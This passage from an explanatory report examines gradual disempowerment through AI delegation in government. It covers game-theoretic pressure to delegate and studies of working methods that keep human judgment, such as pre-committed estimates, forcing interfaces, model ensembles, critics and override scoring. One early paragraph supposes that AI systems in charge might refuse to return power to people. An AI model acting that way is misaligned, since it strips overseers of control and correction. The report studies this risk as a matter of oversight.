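A further argument in the notes is that refusing to hand decisions to AI that is well aligned and more competent than people could be a grave mistake. That argument depends on knowing that the AI is well aligned, and if people can't check this, they have a reason to delegate in ways they can undo. Another is that because the change would be gradual, people could deal with problems as they appeared, with AI's help. This assumes that people would still have the power to act once the problem was obvious.

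Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a trend may stall, split or reverse. In the British experiment on AI in government, about two-thirds of participants who read about AI's risks wanted less of it, which fits his view. But that preference doesn't ensure that AI use will fall. Jedlička expects conflict rather than a smooth correction, and a government facing unrest might rely on AI even more.

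Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take power back. The AI systems in charge might not return it, people might lack the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex. The first reason applies only once people have lost control. The second could apply much sooner, especially if the knowledge collapse that Acemoglu and colleagues model occurs. The third resembles the problem of replacing any old computer system, which is expensive but rarely impossible.

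### Holding back alone

A leader who accepts Kulveit's argument may still decide that acting on it is too risky. If she insists on slower human deliberation and a rival country doesn't, her country may fall behind. The invented payoffs below show the problem from one country's side, with higher numbers being better.

| | Rival keeps human deliberation | Rival delegates to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps human deliberation | 3 | 1 |
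| Country delegates to AI | 4 | 2 |

The country gains one point by delegating, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both delegate and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of individually sensible choices that lead to a bad joint result.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that such a game will be repeated, which makes cooperation possible. Let w be how much a country values the next round compared with the present one. Suppose each country delegates forever once the other has done so. Holding back is then worth 3 / (1 − w) in total, and delegating now is worth 4 + 2w / (1 − w). Holding back is at least as good if w is 0.5 or more, so two patient governments could keep an agreement to hold back.

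They could do so only if each could tell whether the other had delegated. That would be difficult because AI drafts leave little trace outside the office that requested them. Britain's Ministry of Defence doesn't keep a central record even of its own staff's use of AI in policy documents.

But the table doesn't fit every decision. A general under attack may lose a battle by deliberating for an extra day, but a health minister who spends another week deciding how to value the losses from an epidemic gives a neighbouring country no advantage. Competition is a reason to delegate work only where speed or accuracy gives an advantage over a rival.

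### The cost of one more delegation

People usually object to a delegation because it might damage the quality of an estimate, a leader's ability to explain it or her staff's skills. Kulveit adds harms that a leader has little reason to consider. When one ministry or company gains an advantage by delegating, its rivals come under pressure to do the same. The harm may also depend on how much other people have already delegated. In the five-member committee, the third AI seat might bring advice as good as the first did. Someone who judged each seat on its own merits could therefore approve all three, even though people can form a majority without AI in four ways after the first seat and can't form one at all after the third.

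The health minister may still be right to accept her 20% estimate, but someone with a view of the whole government has reason to keep count of such delegations, since no single minister would. The risk that they add up also supports Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. The result of such a test matters more than the number of AI drafts a ministry uses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people never again have a realistic way to regain it, and excludes dependence and temporary delegation. By that standard, a ministry that could produce its own epidemic estimate within a month of switching the system off has become dependent on AI but has not lost control of the task.

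## Which working methods keep judgment in human hands, and what do they cost?

A ministry can do without its AI system for a while only if its people have kept using their own judgment while the system was running. Researchers have tested several methods meant to keep them doing so, including writing an estimate before reading the draft, interfaces that slow readers down, panels of several models and appointed critics. Choosing the question without AI and scoring every override are still mostly recommendations, supported only by indirect evidence. The tested methods tend to help people resist wrong advice, but some also make them reject good advice.

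### Writing an estimate first

Before a health minister opens her AI-drafted forecast, she writes down her own probability of an epidemic and her reasons for it. She then reads the draft and records her final probability. This guards against anchoring on the draft's number and leaves a record of how much she changed her estimate after reading it.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 radiologists read animal X-rays with help from an AI. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and eight made their own diagnosis first. On findings where experts usually agree, those who diagnosed first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Their overall accuracy was almost the same (90% against 91%). Diagnosing first took no longer, but those who did it changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's, although the AI alone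 was right 94% of the time.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a larger trial with 70 American doctors, using the same cases as Goh's team. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference works, 82% if they answered first and then consulted the AI, and 85% if they consulted it from the start. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who began with the AI scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. Answering first added about a minute to a case of ten or eleven minutes.

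The trial also showed that giving the AI your own answer, as people usually do when asking for a second opinion, can sway its response. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen any. The minister should therefore keep her estimate out of the prompt, which takes no extra work.

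A leader who writes an estimate before seeing the AI's still has to decide how much weight it deserves. In an experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people's final forecasts put a weight of about 0.65 on a company's AI and 0.35 on their own first estimate. With those weights, a minister who wrote 10% and then read 20% would end up at 16.5%, just below her threshold of 16.7% for buying the reserve. Writing her estimate first would have preserved useful information if she knew something about her hospitals that the system didn't, but if her 10% was a guess, the purchase would have been stopped by a guess. In Ming's pilot study, the people who used a model to check a guess they had already made did worst.

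She should therefore be free to write "I don't know" before she sees the draft. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice lowered the rate at which people suspended judgment by about 16 percentage points. Higher stakes reduced the confidence people gained from the advice, but did not make them noticeably more willing to say they didn't know.

### Interfaces that make people think first

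Software can enforce a pause that a busy reader would skip. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this with 199 online participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at a picture of a meal and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. One design required an answer before showing the AI's suggestion, another made people wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of cases.

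| Result | No AI | AI shown at once | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The designs made people much better at catching the AI's errors, but they still did worse in those cases than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the figures, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain.

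People also gave the poorest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following wrong advice, so a ministry that lets officials choose their own software should expect them to switch such features off. On average, the designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that medicine and aviation have long used checklists and pauses for the same purpose, and both fields make them compulsory where mistakes are most dangerous. A ministry could require them for drafts that lead to large or irreversible spending.

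### Choosing the question and options without AI

Siemens Professional Education, a training unit of the German company, ran a foresight process without AI in 2023 and repeated it in 2025 with generative AI for parts of the work. Researchers compared the two cycles using working documents, time records, interviews and focus groups.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to draft a trend profile | About 3.5 | About 1.25 |
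| Outside reports analysed | 3 | 16 |
| Trends on the long list | 73 | 87 |
| Initiatives given priority | 4 | 8 |
| Length of the whole cycle | Tied to annual planning | Unchanged |

Staff defined the scope and selected every source before giving the AI any material. The AI then summarised the reports, drafted profiles and proposed early ideas for initiatives, which 57 experts were asked to challenge. Routine analytical work roughly halved, but spending on outside advice and tools rose moderately. One participant said speed was worthless if people didn't trust the results or feel involved.

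Some commentators conclude that companies should put human review before the AI step instead of leaving people to skim the output. The advice is sensible, but the study didn't test it, because Siemens never ran a cycle in which AI chose the scope or the sources. Participants rated AI's value for setting the scope at 1.9 out of 5, but they had not used it for that. Other things may also have changed over the two years, and eight initiatives are not necessarily better than four.

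*Outsmarting uncertainty*, published by QUT, an Australian university that offers businesses help with such projects, describes more dramatic results from AI foresight than the Siemens case. It reports that a government pilot cut staff hours by 60 to 70% and produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four. The two cases are compatible, since Siemens also saved hours but had no reason to finish early. No one in either case measured whether the resulting strategy was better.

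Using this method, the minister would spend an afternoon with her officials before anyone writes a prompt. They would agree on the question, list the options and define success. They would then ask the system what they had left out. It might suggest paying a domestic factory to keep spare capacity, which is missing from her original list. The ministry would keep both lists so that it knows where each option came from. The method takes up officials' time, and they may become attached to a narrow list. Nobody seems to have tested whether teams that work in this order define problems better.

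### Using several models

Averaging several forecasts helps only if they differ. For any question, the squared error of the average equals

average squared error of the forecasts − average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean

Suppose three models forecast a 10%, 20% and 30% chance of an event, and it doesn't happen. Their squared errors average 0.0467, and their average squared distance from the mean forecast of 20% is 0.0067. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the squared error of the combined forecast, 0.04. If all three models had forecast 20%, the combined forecast would have had the same error, but averaging would not have reduced it below the models' average error.

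*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 113 forecasting questions. With a limit of five forecasts per question, the best mix drew on four different models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate alone, but leaving it out reduced accuracy the most because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost interchangeable. The researchers, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, chose the best mix on the same questions they used to score it, so its advantage would probably shrink on new ones.

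Buying models from different companies is not enough to get independent advice. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. By the averaging formula given earlier, combining three such models would cut the squared error by only about 15%. Spiro's conclusion that they act as a single oracle is too strong, because he measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If half the events happen, even forecasters who guess at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors correlated at 0.86.

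Multiple-choice tests give better evidence of shared mistakes because models can choose different wrong answers. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong on one such test, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including some that the majority vote got wrong.

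People may then give too much weight to agreement. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people to predict strangers' incomes, reoffending or dating choices with advice from one, three or five simple AI models. In two of the three tasks, people answered more accurately with three advisers than with one, and five brought no further improvement. But on the income task, people whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, compared with 60% when one of the three dissented.

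Extra models cost little, so their main drawback is the false confidence they can create. The minister's officials can limit it by telling her whether the models used the same sources.

### Assigning someone to argue against the draft

Adversarial questioning, which challenges an AI recommendation directly, has unusually strong support from one experiment. The 156 participants worked on military cyber-intelligence tasks with AI recommendations. Some used adversarial questioning, others generated alternative scenarios or had help with probabilities, and a control group had none of these aids. Questioning worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group, and it helped most when the evidence was ambiguous.

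That gain is 1.3 standard deviations, about twice the largest effect in Buçinca's experiment, and was measured with roughly 39 people in each group. First results this large often shrink when others repeat the experiment, and nobody seems to have repeated this one yet. The result is a good reason to try adversarial questioning, though the gain may well be smaller than 13 points.

AI can also act as the critic. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates, with some of the facts known to only one member. With an AI facilitator, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without help. The facilitator, which didn't have the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against a consensus that formed too quickly. The experiment can't separate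 the effects of these three interventions, so the devil's advocacy may have contributed little. It does show that AI can improve a decision by helping people share what they know, without recommending an answer.

People assigned to dissent often argue weakly for views they don't hold, according to research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). The minister would do better to pick an official who really doubts the draft. If nobody does, a model can supply objections, which may also make it easier for junior staff to speak up. After working with an AI critic, one participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the effort was wasted if the outcome stayed the same.

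Preparing a serious objection to a strategy could take an official a day or more. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a purchase of 100 million, but too much for a weekly update.

### The price of an override

An override can make a forecast less accurate without doing any harm, or do a great deal of harm with a small loss of accuracy. If the true probability is p and someone states f, the expected Brier score is

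p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Nobody can avoid the term p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The override therefore adds (f − p)². Suppose the draft's 20% is exactly right, and the reserve costs 100 million and would avert a loss of 600 million.

| Probability the minister states | Added to expected Brier score | Decision | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no override) | 0 | Buy | 100 million |
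| 35% | 0.0225 | Buy | 100 million |
| 10% | 0.01 | Do not buy | 120 million |

Raising the forecast from 20% to 35% incurs more than twice the Brier penalty of lowering it to 10%, but it costs the country nothing because both 20% and 35% are above her threshold for the purchase. Lowering it to 10% stops the purchase and adds 20 million to the average cost. A ministry that judged overrides by the Brier score alone would criticise the harmless change to 35% more severely.

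In reality she can't be sure the draft is right. Suppose the true probability is either her 10% or the draft's 20%. Not buying saves an average of 40 million if she is right, because the expected loss is only 60 million, and costs an average of 20 million if the draft is right. She should therefore refuse to buy if she has more than one chance in three of being right. A leader can have good reason to overrule a system that is usually more accurate than she is, as long as a mistaken override costs less than a correct one saves.

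### Recording and scoring every override

A useful record would contain the draft's figure, the leader's figure, her reason for the change and the decision each figure implied. The ministry would add the outcome later and score both forecasts. It would also have to score the drafts she accepted, or it would miss the errors she should have caught.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that scoring matters. Participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI that had consistently argued for either right or wrong answers in earlier rounds. When people learned the correct answer after each round, the AI persuaded them 67% of the time if it had argued for right answers and 21% of the time if it had argued for wrong ones. Without that feedback, the AI that had argued for wrong answers still persuaded them 48%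 of the time. These were quiz questions with immediate answers, and nobody has tested an override record in a ministry. But the result suggests that people learn little about a system's reliability from using it unless they find out when it was wrong.

One leader's record will rarely be long enough to judge her by. Suppose an official keeps lowering correct forecasts of 20% to 10%. Each override makes her Brier score 0.03 better if the event doesn't happen and 0.17 worse if it does. The average loss is 0.01, but chance makes it so hard to detect that finding it with 80% probability would take about 500 separate overrides. A ministry could collect that many by pooling short-range forecasts from all its officials, but this would take some clerical work, and staff might stop overriding forecasts to protect their scores.

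Changes to values belong in a separate column because later events can't prove them wrong. If the minister lowers the averted loss from 600 million to 400 million because she thinks the draft overstated the harm of closing schools, the record can only preserve her reason so that parliament can ask about it.

### When there is no time

People rely a little more on AI advice in a crisis, when they have the least opportunity to check it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, time pressure raised the weight of the AI's figure in people's final estimates from 0.41 to 0.48 and lowered the weight of their own figure from 0.57 to 0.50.

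Writing down a number takes seconds, so the minister can keep that habit in most emergencies. She has to do the slower work beforehand, in a quiet month, when her ministry can agree on the options, value the losses, choose which systems to consult and have a critic attack the plan. When a warning arrives, she needs to check only whether the probability has crossed her threshold and whether anything used to set that threshold has changed. For example, if panic buying has doubled the price of the reserve to 200 million, her threshold is now 33.3%, and a 20% forecast no longer justifies the purchase. This recommendation is untested, and it will fail in a crisis that nobody prepared for.

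### Reviews that turn into signatures

Even a good procedure can become less effective over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI's steps stop paying attention to what they approve. They recommend training people to notice fatigue, rotating reviewers, building pauses into software and protecting the skills that reviewers need. Their position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test these remedies. Rotation also has a drawback, because a new reviewer knows less about the subject.

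The minister's written estimate could lose its value in the same way. An official who knows that the draft usually gives about 20% can write 20% in advance without thinking, and a record of overrides wouldn't reveal this.

A ministry could distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones by occasionally planting errors in drafts, such as inserting a false figure or removing an obvious option. The researchers in Pakistan tested doctors this way. If the reviewers caught all of 30 planted errors, the ministry could be fairly confident that they miss fewer than one in ten errors of that kind. Someone would have to keep track of every planted error and correct it before the draft reached the minister. The test would also reveal little about whether reviewers catch errors subtler than those planted.
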